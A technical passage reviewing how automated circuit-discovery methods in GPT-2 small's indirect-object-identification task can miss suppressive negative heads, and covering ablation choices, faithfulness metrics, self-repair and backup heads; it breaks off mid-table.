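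| ACDC with logit difference, τ = 0.067 | 98 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| ACDC with KL, τ = 0.095 | 34 | 1.2 | −1.7 |
| Hand-made, eight heads | 464 | 0.83 | −0.62 |
| Hand-made, selected edges | 37 | 1.1 | −1.6 |

The circuit that ACDC found with the logit difference scores below the full model, while the larger of the two KL circuits scores slightly above it. So a circuit found with KL can overshoot the full model's score, and one found with a right-answer objective doesn't always do so. The logit-difference circuit lies between the two KL circuits in size and KL, so there is no sign in the table that using the task score made the match worse. The logit-difference circuit has 79% fewer edges than the eight-head circuit and scores better on every measure.

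However, these numbers can't show whether a right-answer objective misses suppressive components on this task. Conmy and colleagues mention that earlier work found harmful components on Docstring as well as on IOI, but they don't say whether any of the recovered heads they compare is harmful. The hand-made circuits are also a weak standard. Both have a negative mean logit difference, so on average they give a wrong argument a higher logit than the correct one. The eight-head list includes heads 0.2 and 0.4, which turned out to be irrelevant on these prompts, and omits head 1.0, which ACDC found and Heimersheim and Janiak later added to improve their circuit.

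### Finding heads without rewarding an answer

If the problem comes from rewarding a score, one solution is to look for heads that behave differently on the task, regardless of their effect on the output. *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (O'Neill and Bui, 2024) does this with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to encode its input as a few active features and rebuild the input from them.

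They gave GPT-2 small ordinary IOI prompts and altered ones in which a third name replaced the repeated one, then recorded the output of all 144 heads, averaged over token positions. They trained the autoencoder, which had 200 features, on ten prompts, half of each kind. For each head on each prompt, they recorded only the index of the most active feature. A head that does the same thing on both kinds of prompt should produce the same indices on both, while a head that takes part in the task should produce some indices that appear only on the real IOI prompts. The share of such indices is the head's score, and heads that score above a threshold make up the circuit. The process takes seconds and doesn't measure whether a head makes the right name more or less likely.

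The resulting circuit contains both negative heads, 10.7 and 11.10, as well as previous token head 2.2. When the heads outside the circuit are replaced by their outputs on corrupted prompts, the logit difference is 3.62, close to the full model's 3.55. This is good evidence that the negative heads have a clearly detectable effect on the model's activity, and that a learned mask misses them because of its training objective.

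The result is weaker evidence that the method would find suppressive heads elsewhere. O'Neill and Bui set the threshold at the value that best reproduced the known circuit, which nobody could do on a task whose circuit is unknown. The circuit they recovered also has 40 heads, at least 14 of which are not in the known circuit. Forty heads drawn at random would include both negative heads about 8% of the time. The method ignores MLP layers, and it detects that a head's output changes, which doesn't prove the change matters. On Greater-Than, it picked out several heads in the last two layers, although earlier work attributes those layers' role in the task to MLPs. O'Neill and Bui are unsure whether those heads do anything useful.

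The score has no sign, so a user would still have to ablate each head to learn whether it supports or suppresses the answer. That takes little work once the list is down to 40 heads. The user could also check a mask trained with a right-answer loss against such a list. Any listed head that the mask drops would be a candidate for suppression.

Contextual decomposition also finds the two heads. As Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) describe it in *CircuitKIT*, the method splits each activation into a relevant and an irrelevant part, follows both forward through the network, and ranks components by how much relevant signal they contribute to the prediction. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) reports that the method's first pass on IOI picked out 10.7 and 11.10, the three name movers, and three of the backups. The researchers used Wang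 and colleagues' findings to decide which token positions to search, so the known circuit partly guided the search.

### Newer methods that leave the question open

Two more recent methods used IOI as a test and matched the full model's output distribution, so either could have shown whether a better search lets KL recover the negative heads. Neither paper reports whether its method found them.

*IBCircuit* learns a gate for every head. The replacement value is random noise with the same mean and variance as the head's output, so training needs no corrupted prompts. The loss combines KL divergence with a limit on information, and the heads with the largest gates form the circuit.

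The paper reports a better recovery curve on IOI than ACDC, subnetwork probing and a gradient-based method. It doesn't list the recovered heads by class, and a circuit could have a high curve while missing both negative heads, 10.7 and 11.10. The paper also treats a larger logit difference as better when comparing circuits, so leaving out these two heads would improve a circuit's score on that measure, though it would worsen its score on the paper's other measure, KL.

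*MechRL* trains an agent by reinforcement learning to prune GPT-2 small. The agent starts with the 3,000 edges that a gradient-based method ranks highest by absolute score, so strongly suppressive edges have a fair chance of being among them. It then removes edges in batches, or all the edges out of one component at once. Each action earns the change in

(1 − k / 3,000) − 5 · max(0, target − f)

where k is the number of edges left and f is the KL-based faithfulness, which is 1 for a perfect match. The target is the faithfulness of the full set of 3,000 edges, so at the start any loss of faithfulness costs something.

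This reward should strongly favor keeping suppressive components. In the two-head example, removing N lowers f by about 0.037, which lowers the reward by 0.19, while dropping an edge raises it by only 0.0003. N would therefore be worth keeping even if it took a few hundred edges. This prediction could easily be checked on the agent's IOI circuit, which has 1,123 edges and a faithfulness of 0.96, but *MechRL* reports which known components its circuits recovered only for tasks outside the training set, and IOI was a training task. *MechRL* also reports an ACDC circuit for IOI, with 211 edges and a faithfulness of 0.90, but does not state whether it includes the negative heads.

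Papers commonly report only an overall score. *S^3martCirc* does this too, and calls the IOI circuit a reliable reference. Any of these papers could add one sentence stating whether the circuit it found includes heads 10.7 and 11.10.

### How far to trust the reference circuit

The human-identified reference circuit is incomplete. When Conmy and colleagues ran Wang and colleagues' circuit in their own setup, its logit difference was 3.24, compared with 4.11 for the full model, and its KL divergence from the full model was 0.44. A method that matched the model more closely would have to depart from the reference, and every extra edge would count as a mistake in the AUC. The undocumented heads in ACDC's 443-edge circuit may therefore include real parts of the mechanism.

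Some reference edges may also be wrong. Wang and colleagues described connections between classes of heads. To get a list of edges, Conmy and colleagues connected every head in one class to every head in the next, and added all the connections between these heads and the MLP layers. This produced 1,041 edges from 26 heads, and nobody had tested each one. Conmy and colleagues say that their ground truth is not fully reliable.

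The reference circuit's score also varies between studies. It was 13% below the full model's in Wang and colleagues' test and 21% below in Conmy and colleagues'. O'Neill and Bui, who ablated only attention heads and used different corrupted prompts, measured 4.11 for the circuit and 3.55 for the model, so the circuit scored higher even though it includes both negative heads.

The model's mistakes give the clearest evidence of what the reference circuit is missing. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) collected 884 prompts, out of 100,000, on which GPT-2 small scores the wrong name higher. With mean ablation, the reference circuit agreed with the model on 99.5% of the prompts that the model got right but on only 15.2% of its errors. On the other errors, the circuit chose the right name. They then searched for heads to add and for the token positions at which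 each would be active. On fresh prompts, 63 additions raised the share of errors reproduced from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on correct answers fell by 0.4 percentage points. Random additions with the same structure reproduced between 17% and 41% of the errors.

Some of those errors involve the negative name movers. The additions include the outputs of five first-layer heads at the position of the correct name. These outputs change how later heads attend to that name, so the name movers retrieve it less and the negative name movers retrieve it more, which pushes the model towards the wrong answer. Restoring this change in attention was enough to reproduce 35 of the 137 newly recovered errors. A mask could therefore contain both negative name movers (10.7 and 11.10) and still lack the inputs that make them decisive. Three of the five first-layer heads (0.3, 0.5 and 0.6) appear nowhere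 in the reference circuit, so a mask that included head 0.3, for example, would be scored lower for it.

Training on KL did not solve this problem either. In the same study, circuits from ACDC and Edge Pruning, both trained on KL, reproduced about 12% and 11% of the model's errors under mean ablation. A third method that also used KL reproduced 41.7% of the errors, but its circuit needed 6,498 edges.

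A well-known answer can be miscopied or memorized. The list of reference heads in the contextual decomposition paper has 11.0 where Wang and colleagues have 11.10. If the scoring code contains the same error, the method got no credit for finding 11.10, one of the two heads that matter most here. Language-model agents that do interpretability research may have seen the answer in their training data. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces a response from GPT-5 that lists heads of the IOI circuit by number, including 10.7 as a negative name mover. The response wrongly says that this head suppresses the subject's name. On this task, it lowers the logit of the indirect object. An agent that names 10.7 passes the test only if it can also produce the experiment that identifies the head.

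Artificial models avoid some of these problems. Conmy and colleagues used two small transformers compiled from programs, one that reverses a list and one that computes running proportions, so the correct circuit is known. ACDC recovered both circuits perfectly with zero ablation, but its edge-level AUC was only 0.200 and 0.679 with corrupted inputs. Neither program needs a component that suppresses the model's answer, so these models do not test whether a method finds suppressive components. A compiled model with a suppressive component built in would be a cleaner test than IOI.

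They also built a toy model in which either of two heads is enough to produce the output. ACDC returned only one of the two, subnetwork probing returned one along with some unnecessary nodes, and HISP returned neither. Matching the output can't ensure that both heads are found, because the output stays the same when one is removed.

IOI in GPT-2 small is only one case, and probably an easy one. Its two negative heads, 10.7 and 11.10, have large direct effects, whereas McDougall and colleagues found much weaker ones in Llama 2. An objective that misses these two heads is unlikely to find fainter suppression, and even an objective that finds them may not. A learned circuit can also include a negative head without using it for suppression, since Chen and colleagues' three-edge circuit for IOI used 10.7 to get the answer right. Ablating 10.7 and 11.10 one at a time inside the learned circuit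 after training can check for this. If each head plays the same part there as in the full model, ablating it should raise the logit difference.

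## Choosing what replaces the removed components

Ablating head 10.7 inside a learned circuit measures the head's effect relative to the values that replace its output. The result also depends on the values that replaced other components, because 10.7's output depends on the predictions of earlier heads. The choice of replacement values can therefore determine whether training with KL divergence keeps a suppressive head in the circuit.

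### What each replacement leaves in place

The three usual replacements for a component's output are zeros, means and resampled values. Only zeros remove the part of the output that is the same on every prompt. Resampled values, which come from a second prompt, also bring in details of that prompt that may be false of the first. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) proposes a fourth replacement, a constant trained to keep the ablated model's output as close as possible to the full model's.

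The choice of replacement matters most when a suppressive head has nearly the same effect on every prompt. In the earlier two-token model, with the same correct token throughout, suppose head A adds 5.0 to the logit difference. Head N subtracts 1.0 on half of the prompts and 2.0 on the other half, so the full model's logit difference is 4.0 or 3.0. The table shows the result when a mask keeps A and removes N.

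| Replacement for N | What it adds to the logit difference | Circuit's average score | Average KL from full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 5.0 | 0.030 |
| Value from a random prompt | −1.0 or −2.0 | 3.5 | 0.0074 |
| Mean | −1.5 | 3.5 | 0.0037 |
| Constant trained to minimise KL | −1.6 | 3.4 | 0.0035 |

With zero ablation, KL keeps N at any penalty below 0.030 per component. With mean ablation, N survives only below 0.0037, because the mean still subtracts 1.5. The circuit's average score also equals the full model's, so there is no overshoot to warn the user that N is missing. (A adds the same amount everywhere, so mean ablation would make A look dispensable too.)

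IOI is a less extreme case, because the names change from prompt to prompt. An average of 10.7's output over many different names should contain little that acts on "Mary" in particular, but it may still lower names in general. That is enough to make KL understate the effect of removing the head. On the prompt where "Mary" has 49% of the probability, removing a head that lowers only the "Mary" logit by 1.5 gives a KL of 0.26 nats. If the replacement lowers every name's logit by 1.5, and no name besides "Mary" and "John" has much probability, the "Mary" logit returns to its original value and KL falls to 0.011 nats. The logit difference is still 1.5 too high, because the "John" logit has dropped as well, so here the logit difference reveals the missing head much better than KL does.

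### Constants trained to match the model

Li and Janson's replacement value is

a* = the constant a that minimises the average of KL(P ‖ P_a)

where P is the full model's output distribution and P_a is its output with the component fixed at a. They start from the mean and improve the constant by gradient descent.

Their argument for it rests on two ways a replacement can do damage. Deletion removes information the model needs, while spoofing inserts information that is false or conflicts with the rest of the computation. Suppose a model relies on one component to tell two inputs apart. Deleting that information should leave the model undecided between the two answers, with a KL divergence of 0.69 nats. Inserting the component's value from the other input makes the model certain of the wrong answer, so the KL divergence is infinite.

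*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* gives an example in which Pythia-2.8B has to name which of three sports an athlete plays. Mean-ablating the whole model leaves accuracy at about 33%, which is chance. Resampling activations from a second prompt lowers it to 0%, because that prompt always features an athlete from a different sport.

No replacement chosen independently of the prompt can have a lower average loss than a*. A random replacement's average loss is an average of the losses from fixed constants, so it can't be lower than the smallest of them. Li and Janson measured the difference on IOI by ablating each head and MLP layer of GPT-2 small separately. For the median component, the KL with a* was 11.1% of the KL with zero ablation, 17.7% of that with a random IOI prompt, and 33.0% of that with the mean. It was 88.9% of the KL with a matched prompt (the same sentence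 with new names). They attribute the excess over a* entirely to spoofing.

This reading treats a component's constant contribution as if it carried no information, which makes sense for measuring the information a component provides about a particular prompt. But someone looking for suppression may also care about the constant part, and a* can preserve it, as the table shows.

The risk grows when a mask and its constants are trained together, as in Li and Janson's circuit experiments. Each removed head adds 64 trainable numbers and each removed MLP layer adds 768, for a total of about 18,000 if everything in GPT-2 small is ablated. Any of these constants could lower the logits of names in general and so partly replace a missing suppressive head. Li and Janson prefer to match the full model rather than the correct labels, partly because this allows "mitigating mechanisms" to stay in the circuit.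 Their trained constants may make those mechanisms easier to remove, and checking whether the circuit keeps heads 10.7 and 11.10 could settle this.

The constants produce circuits that match the model well. At 1,000 edges on IOI, the KL was 32% lower than with matched prompts, 62% lower than with means and 88% lower than with random prompts. With the constants, the best learned circuit of the same size as the hand-made IOI circuit had a KL only 29% lower. Under the other replacements, learned circuits with fewer edges had a KL 84% to 85% lower than the hand-made one. Li and Janson infer that the usual replacements exaggerate the hand-made circuit's faults. But trained constants can also repair a poor circuit, which would narrow the gap too. Li and Janson acknowledge that their method may bring out mechanisms that the model did not previously use for the task.

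### A negative head needs something to suppress

So far, N's contribution has not depended on A. Head 10.7 is different, because it suppresses a name only when earlier components predict that name and the name already occurs in the text. Suppose instead that N cancels 30% of whatever A adds. With zero ablation, the logit difference is

d = 5.0 · z_A · (1 − 0.3 · z_N)

N subtracts 1.5 when A's gate is at 1, 0.75 when it is at 0.5, and nothing when it is at 0. When A's gate is at 0, N's gate has no effect on any loss, so only the sparsity penalty affects it. A mask that weakens the name movers early in training therefore also weakens the training signal for keeping head 10.7, even under KL.

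What replaces the name movers matters as well. The copy-suppression mechanism suggests three outcomes on the prompt about Mary and John:

- Zeros or a mean over many names leave only a weak prediction of "Mary", so 10.7 has little to suppress.
- Outputs from a prompt with three unrelated names predict names that do not occur in the text. Head 10.7 finds no earlier occurrence to attend to and again does little.
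- Outputs from a prompt whose answer is "John" predict a name that does occur. Head 10.7 should attend to "John" and lower its logit, which raises the logit difference.

In the third case, a head that hurts the score in the intact model would appear to help. Zhang and Nanda used altered prompts of this kind but avoided the problem by inserting each head's original output into the altered run. In mask training, however, a kept head recomputes its output from whatever inputs it receives.

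A mask over edges can also keep head 10.7 and its edge to the output while cutting the edges that bring it the name movers' prediction. The head would then appear in the circuit without suppressing much. To measure its real contribution, a user has to restore those inputs before ablating it.

### Nodes, edges and whole sources

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) measured how much these choices matter. Wang and colleagues had described the IOI circuit as a set of edges at particular token positions, but they tested it by mean-ablating whole heads, and found that it recovered 87% of the full model's logit difference. When the 2024 study instead mean-ablated every edge outside the circuit at specific token positions, the median recovery across prompts was well over 100%.

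The circuit contains both negative heads, so the overshoot can't come from their absence. It may occur because the edge list lacks connections from the name movers to the negative heads, which would leave the negative heads with less to suppress. The study does not test this.

Resampling gave lower scores than mean ablation, but the difference was statistically significant only for nodes, not for edges. Ablating the outside components at every token position, instead of following the positions specified by the circuit, lowered the scores further. Faithfulness rose steadily as more prompts were included in the mean.

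Even the order of averaging changed the result. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences first and then took the ratio. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4.0 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3.0 and 1.0. The ratio of the averages is 98%, but the average of the ratios is 538%, because dividing by 0.1 gives 1,000% on the second prompt. In the study's data, a few prompts reached tens of thousands of percent. An overshoot in an average of ratios may therefore come from a few prompts where the model's logit difference is close to zero.

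The study's case for defining a circuit relative to its ablation method rests on one of Conmy and colleagues' compiled transformers, which computes the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One edge carries only token positions, which are the same for every input. The circuit needs this edge under zero ablation, which destroys the positions, but not under resampling, which replaces them with identical ones. Conmy and colleagues used the zero-ablation circuit as the ground truth but searched for it by resampling from corrupted inputs, which explains their low scores on the compiled models. When the 2024 study used resampling for both the reference circuits and the search, and had every method operate on edges, all three methods recovered the circuits perfectly.

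As with those token positions, whether a circuit should contain constant suppression depends on whether the user counts it as part of the behaviour. For IOI, the study recommends zero ablation to include the mechanism that makes the model output a name at all, and mean ablation to take that mechanism as given. This assumes the mean is taken over IOI-like prompts, since a mean over ordinary web text would also remove most of the information that a name comes next.

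In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found an even larger effect from which edges the test leaves connected. They compared edge-level evaluation, which keeps only the selected edges, with source-level evaluation, which keeps every outgoing edge of any node with at least one selected edge. They used ACDC to find 75 circuits in five Pythia models of 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. In the task, the model sees five words followed by a target word, then ten other words, then the first five again, and has to repeat the target. Source-level evaluation raised the circuits' apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

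Makou and colleagues mainly wanted to find out whether models process rare and common words differently. Circuits found with words of different frequencies had different edges, but they worked on each other's prompts. In the four larger models, a core of edges shared across most frequency bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Source-level evaluation hid this pattern because it restored so many of the edges the algorithm had removed.

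Source-level evaluation could hide missing suppression in the same way. If a mask cuts head 10.7's edge to the output but keeps its edge to a later head, this evaluation restores the direct suppression, so the score is for a different circuit from the one the mask specifies. Makou and colleagues report accuracy on a copying task and do not single out suppressive heads, so this remains a prediction. The error can go in either direction. Edge-level testing raised the IOI circuit's score in the 2024 study but lowered accuracy on the copying task, presumably because source-level evaluation can restore both helpful and harmful connections.

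### When faithfulness prefers the worse circuit

If replacement values distort a circuit's inputs, the circuit might score well on faithfulness because it is robust to the distortion. Geng and colleagues tested this by comparing pairs of equal-sized circuits, so that neither had an advantage from keeping more components. They used four tasks with published circuits (IOI, Greater-Than, Docstring and three-letter acronyms) and ten small models with known mechanisms.

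Each circuit received two scores. The first was faithfulness, the negative KL divergence from the full model on 100 validation prompts. The second was held-out agreement, the share of 100 different prompts on which the circuit gave the same answer as the full model, right or wrong. On Greater-Than, the second score was instead whether the predicted year was later than the starting year. Agreement was always measured with resampling, using three replacement prompts for each test prompt. A pair of circuits counts as misranked if the one with the better faithfulness score has the worse held-out score.

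They first made the circuits by hand, replacing anywhere from one component to 75% of a published circuit with components from outside it. No search algorithm was involved, yet KL under resampling misranked 4.4% to 7.8% of pairs of edited circuits on the four language-model tasks. No replacement was the most reliable in every comparison. On Greater-Than, the error rate rose from 4.4% under resampling to 53.4% under zero ablation. When they compared edited IOI circuits with the published one, mean ablation had the highest error rate, at 33.9%, compared with 3.9% for zero ablation.

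They then ran four discovery methods 30 times on each task. Under resampling, KL misranked 15.9% of pairs from edge attribution patching, 24.4% from a variant of it that averages gradients along a path between two inputs, 20.6% from ACDC, and 13.2% from subnetwork probing adapted to edges. The table pools the pairs from all four methods on the four language-model tasks.

| Faithfulness score | Resampling | Mean | Zero |
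|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 18.0% | 27.6% | 41.2% |
| Logit difference | 16.4% | 27.0% | 38.2% |
| Probability difference | 17.6% | 30.4% | 39.9% |

A score unrelated to held-out agreement would misrank about half of the pairs, or fewer if some pairs tied. The zero-ablation scores are therefore not much better than chance for choosing between circuits from the same method.

Most of the mistakes under resampling were small, however. KL misranked 959 pairs, with a median difference in held-out score of 0.67 percentage points, or two answers out of 300 on a task with one answer per prompt. Only 36 of these pairs differed by 5 points or more. Under zero ablation, 506 of 2,192 misranked pairs differed by at least 5 points, which is harder to dismiss as noise.

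To find out whether the replacement values caused the errors, Geng and colleagues chose 100 pairs of circuits that KL misranked on both the validation and the held-out prompts. They left both circuits in each pair unchanged but restored some of the full model's original signals on excluded connections. For each pair, they tried up to 50 sets of connections and checked the successful sets on the held-out prompts. At least one set reversed the ranking in 96 of the 100 cases, including 49 of the 50 in which the original replacement was resampling.

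In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the eligible groups of connections was enough to correct the ranking. The typical successful set at that level restored 17 connections into a single component. This is good evidence that rankings can depend on a few inputs to the kept components, but weaker evidence that distorted inputs explain misranking in general, because the search made up to 50 attempts per pair. The most useful comparison would be with how often the same search overturns a correct ranking.

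### Whether misranking tells us about missing suppression

Context distortion is plausibly a problem for negative heads, because their effect depends on the predictions that reach them. The study did not isolate negative heads, so applying its results to them is an inference. Held-out agreement is also a poor way to detect these heads.

Agreement measures whether the circuit and the full model choose the same answer, regardless of how confident they are. Removing head 10.7 raises the score of the correct name, "Mary", so the answer doesn't change on prompts where the full model already chose "Mary". The difference could show up only on prompts where the full model is wrong or nearly tied. GPT-2 small gets fewer than 1% of IOI prompts wrong, so a set of 100 would contain about one mistake at most.

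The study's criterion could even count a correct preference between two circuits as a mistake. In a small example, the full model scores 3.5 on each of the first 99 prompts and 0.2 on the last. One circuit keeps the suppressive head and matches the model on the first 99 prompts, but it scores −0.1 on the last and so gives the other answer. A second circuit of the same size lacks the suppressive head and scores 1.5 higher than the model on every prompt.

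| Circuit | Average KL from full model | Agreement with model's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the suppressive head | 0.0001 | 99% |
| Lacks the suppressive head | 0.023 | 100% |

The circuit with the suppressive head scores much better on KL, but the one without it scores better on held-out agreement. Geng and colleagues would record this pair as misranked. Some of the 18.0% could be of this kind, but the published rates don't show how many.

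For the same reason, the similar rates for KL and logit difference do not mean the two are equally good at keeping suppressive components. The logit difference in this study is a raw margin, so it rewards a circuit for exceeding the full model's margin, and held-out agreement rarely falls when that happens.

Zero ablation may distort the circuit's inputs more than resampling does, which could explain the rise from 18.0% to 41.2%. But agreement was always measured with resampling, so the faithfulness score and the agreement test used the same replacement method only in the table's first column. Part of the rise may come from the mismatch in the other columns. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that agreement under resampling does not show that a circuit has recovered the model's mechanism.

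### A rule for choosing and reporting replacement values

Matched prompts are a sensible default for training a mask meant to explain a choice between answers. The altered prompt should differ from the original only in the tokens that determine the answer. If the mask is also meant to find suppression, the altered prompt's likely answers should not occur in the original prompt, because a negative head might otherwise suppress the wrong answer.

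The user should then rescore the finished circuit, without retraining it, using a mean over many altered prompts and, separately, zeros as replacements. A circuit that matches the model under the mean but overshoots under zeros may lack a suppressive head whose average effect the mean preserves. Zeros also disturb later components, so the overshoot does not prove this, but it is a reason to ablate the suspected head in the full model. Trained constants are better suited to finding how small a sufficient circuit can be than to deciding whether a model contains suppression.

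A claim that a circuit has no suppressive heads should hold under at least two kinds of replacement. Whoever makes the claim should report:

- the replacement values used in training and in scoring, the prompts they came from, and how many prompts went into any mean;
- whether the test ablated nodes or edges, at which token positions, and whether it restored any edge that the mask had removed;
- the raw scores of the full model, the circuit and the empty circuit under each replacement, with their spread across prompts and the order of averaging;
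- for any suppressive head in the circuit, its effect with its original inputs restored as well as with the circuit's own inputs.

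## Looking for backups and self-repair that the mask does not show

When a test ablates a component, later components receive altered inputs, and some of them make up for the loss. The ablation then understates the component's contribution. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure this self-repair by comparing the change in an ablated head's direct effect (what its own output adds to the correct token's logit) with the change in that logit after every later component has responded. If a head adds 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, later components have supplied the other 0.3.

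Rushing and Nanda ablated single heads in several model families on ordinary training text. They found self-repair for many heads in later layers, but the amount varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the repair exceeded the head's original effect, so the model did better without the head.

Adding one more head to the invented model from the previous section shows how this can happen. Head A adds 5.0 to the logit difference, and head N cancels 30% of what A adds. The new head, B, adds 3.0 only when A is absent.

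| Head | Adds in the intact model | Adds with A ablated | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.0 | 0 | −5.0 |
| N | −1.5 | 0 | +1.5 |
| B | 0 | 3.0 | +3.0 |
| Total | 3.5 | 3.0 | −0.5 |

Ablating A removes a direct effect of 5.0 but lowers the score by only 0.5. B makes up 3.0 of the 4.5 difference, and N makes up the other 1.5 because it no longer has anything to cancel.

### Backup heads and negative heads with less to suppress

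Wang and colleagues discovered the backup heads while checking whether they had missed any name movers. They ablated all three name movers together, and the logit difference fell by only 5%. They then measured the direct effect of every remaining head and called the eight most influential ones backup name movers. In the intact model, four of these heads behave much like name movers, two copy both names equally, one mostly copies the first "John", and one seems to track the subjects of clauses.

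McDougall and colleagues found evidence in the weights that the name movers' output makes negative heads attend more to the copied name and backup heads attend less to it. When the name movers are ablated, the backup heads attend more to "Mary" and copy it, while the negative heads attend less to it and suppress it less. Both changes raise the logit difference.

McDougall and colleagues calculated that heads 10.7 and 11.10 account for 39% of self-repair by dividing the two heads' gain in direct effect by the total gain of all later components. They describe ablating all three name movers, but name mover 10.0 appears among the responding heads in their plot, so they probably ablated only 9.6 and 9.9.

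Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, zero-ablating all three name movers. The table shows how much each group of heads added directly to the logit difference.

| Heads | Intact model | Name movers ablated | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 2.52 | 0 | −2.52 |
| 8 backups | 0.57 | 1.68 | +1.11 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 | +1.17 |

The model's logit difference fell only from 2.57 to 2.29. The other 133 heads compensated for slightly more of the loss than the backups did, although Gong and colleagues emphasise the backups. Those 133 heads include 10.7 and 11.10, which probably account for much of that compensation, given the 39% in the earlier experiment. Searching only for backups would therefore miss about half of the repair that comes from heads.

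### Repair by MLP layers, normalisation and softmax

McGrath and colleagues (2023) named self-repair the Hydra effect. Rushing and Nanda report that McGrath and colleagues ablated entire layers on one set of prompts and found that later MLP layers normally erase part of what earlier components write. If an earlier component adds x to a logit and an MLP layer responds by subtracting 0.7x, ablating the earlier component also removes that response, so the logit falls by only 0.3x.

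Rushing and Nanda traced this erasure to individual neurons. In Llama-7B, whose MLP layers have 11,008 neurons each, they ablated one late head and looked at the tokens where its direct effect was largest. In more than 40% of these cases, a single neuron in the last layer made up for at least 10% of that effect. The neurons differ between prompts. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron ranked among the top ten for repair on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

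A mask that keeps or drops whole MLP layers can't show suppressive neurons inside a layer that looks supportive as a whole. In Pythia-160M, the last MLP layer almost always raised the correct token's logit, but the neuron in it that contributed most to self-repair typically lowered that logit.

The normalisation step before the unembedding also causes self-repair. It divides the residual stream by a scale S that is proportional to the stream's length. If an ablated head was writing in the same direction as the rest of the stream, the stream gets shorter and the scale falls to S′. Every remaining contribution then grows by the factor S/S′:

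change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) · original logit + (S/S′) · change in the head's direct effect

Suppose the original logit is 15, the head added 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so rescaling alone makes up for more than half of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat the figure as rough because self-repair is noisy. On the tokens where one head in Pythia-160M mattered most, they found that ablating it reduced the scale 90.66% of the time with resample ablation, 98.75% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation.

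Scoring a learned circuit means ablating most of the model at once, which could reduce the norm of the residual stream much more than ablating one head does. With zero ablation, part of an overshoot could therefore come from rescaling rather than missing suppression. A user can separate the two effects by holding the normalization scale at its full-model value while scoring the circuit.

*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) describes a form of repair inside a single attention head. A head computes a score for each earlier token, and softmax turns the scores into attention weights that sum to 1. Suppose a head gives half its attention to each of two tokens that carry the same information. Lowering one token's score moves its weight to the other, so the head's output changes only if both scores fall.

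The gradient has the same blind spot. If s is a token's attention weight and g is the slope of the model's output with respect to that weight, then

slope for the score of token j = s_j · Σ s_k · (g_j − g_k)

summed over the other tokens k. Tokens with the same information have the same g, so their terms cancel. Any other token has a weight close to zero, and the whole slope is tiny even though the head depends on the attended information. Edin and colleagues found cases of this in every input they tested, with averages between 65 and 1,200 per input, depending on the model and dataset.

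A gate on a head's whole output avoids this problem, but an edge mask may not, because it also gates the inputs that determine where the head attends. If almost no gradient passes through the attention scores, the gates on the edges that set those scores receive almost no signal, and the sparsity penalty can remove them.

Edin and colleagues propose a remedy called GIM, which recomputes the softmax at a higher temperature during backpropagation. This gives more weight to tokens with different information, so the differences no longer cancel. With scores of 5, 5 and 0, where only the third token's information differs, doubling the temperature raises the product s_j · s_k for the first and third tokens from about 0.002 to 0.019. GIM also treats the normalisation scale as constant and halves the gradient wherever two inputs are multiplied together. It still estimates signed effects on the answer's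 score, so ranking edges by those signed values would keep putting suppressive edges last.

### Why training drops a backup

With a gate on each head, the logit difference in the invented model is

d = 5.0 · z_A · (1 − 0.3 · z_N) + 3.0 · (1 − z_A) · z_B

The slope of a loss L with respect to B's gate is therefore 3.0 · (1 − z_A) · L′(d). When A's gate is 1, this slope is zero for both right-answer and matching losses, so the sparsity penalty removes B. Randomly sampled gates help a little early in training, because B affects the output on steps where A's gate is below 1, but this effect disappears as A's gate settles at 1.

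Real backups are not completely dormant. The eight backups in the experiment by Gong and colleagues add a total of 0.57 in the intact model, or about 0.07 each. In the two-token model, removing a head that adds 0.07 raises KL by less than 0.0001 nats, so almost any useful penalty would remove that head.

Self-repair can also make the mask keep the backup instead of the main head. B alone scores 3.0, with a KL of only 0.004 from the full model. A and N together match the full model exactly, but keeping both heads incurs the penalty twice. Once λ exceeds 0.004, the best circuit is B alone, even though B does nothing in the intact model. This is less likely on IOI, where eight backups together do less than the three name movers.

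### Comparing the circuit and the model after the same knockout

Because a circuit can match the intact model without any backups, Wang and colleagues proposed a second requirement, which they call completeness. The circuit should still match the model after the same heads are missing from both. If F is the average logit difference, M the full model, C the circuit and K any subset of the circuit's heads, then

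incompleteness = | F(C without K) − F(M without K) |

should be small for every K. Their motivating example is a model with two identical circuits, either of which is enough. Keeping one gives perfect faithfulness. Removing that one from both leaves an empty circuit and a model that still works.

Even if K contains only whole heads, the 26-head IOI circuit has about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues sampled them in three ways. They drew some at random, removed each class of heads in turn, and used a greedy search that added heads to K to maximize the mismatch. Random sets and whole classes gave small mismatches. The greedy search found sets with mismatches of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference. These sets usually mixed heads from several classes and had no clear interpretation.

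The greedy search did about as much damage to the simpler circuit, which has no backup or negative heads, as to the full hand-made circuit, although random and class removals had clearly distinguished the two. The full circuit therefore handles the loss of whole classes well but is not complete by Wang and colleagues' definition. A learned mask that passes only the random and class tests could also fail the greedy search.

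Gong and colleagues use a variant that compares how far the circuit's score and the model's score fall when the name movers are ablated. For each, they subtract the score after ablation from the score before, then take the difference between the two falls. This matters for suppression, as the invented model illustrates.

| Circuit | Score | Score with A ablated | Mismatch in score after ablation | Mismatch in the fall |
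|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, N and B (full model) | 3.5 | 3.0 | 0 | 0 |
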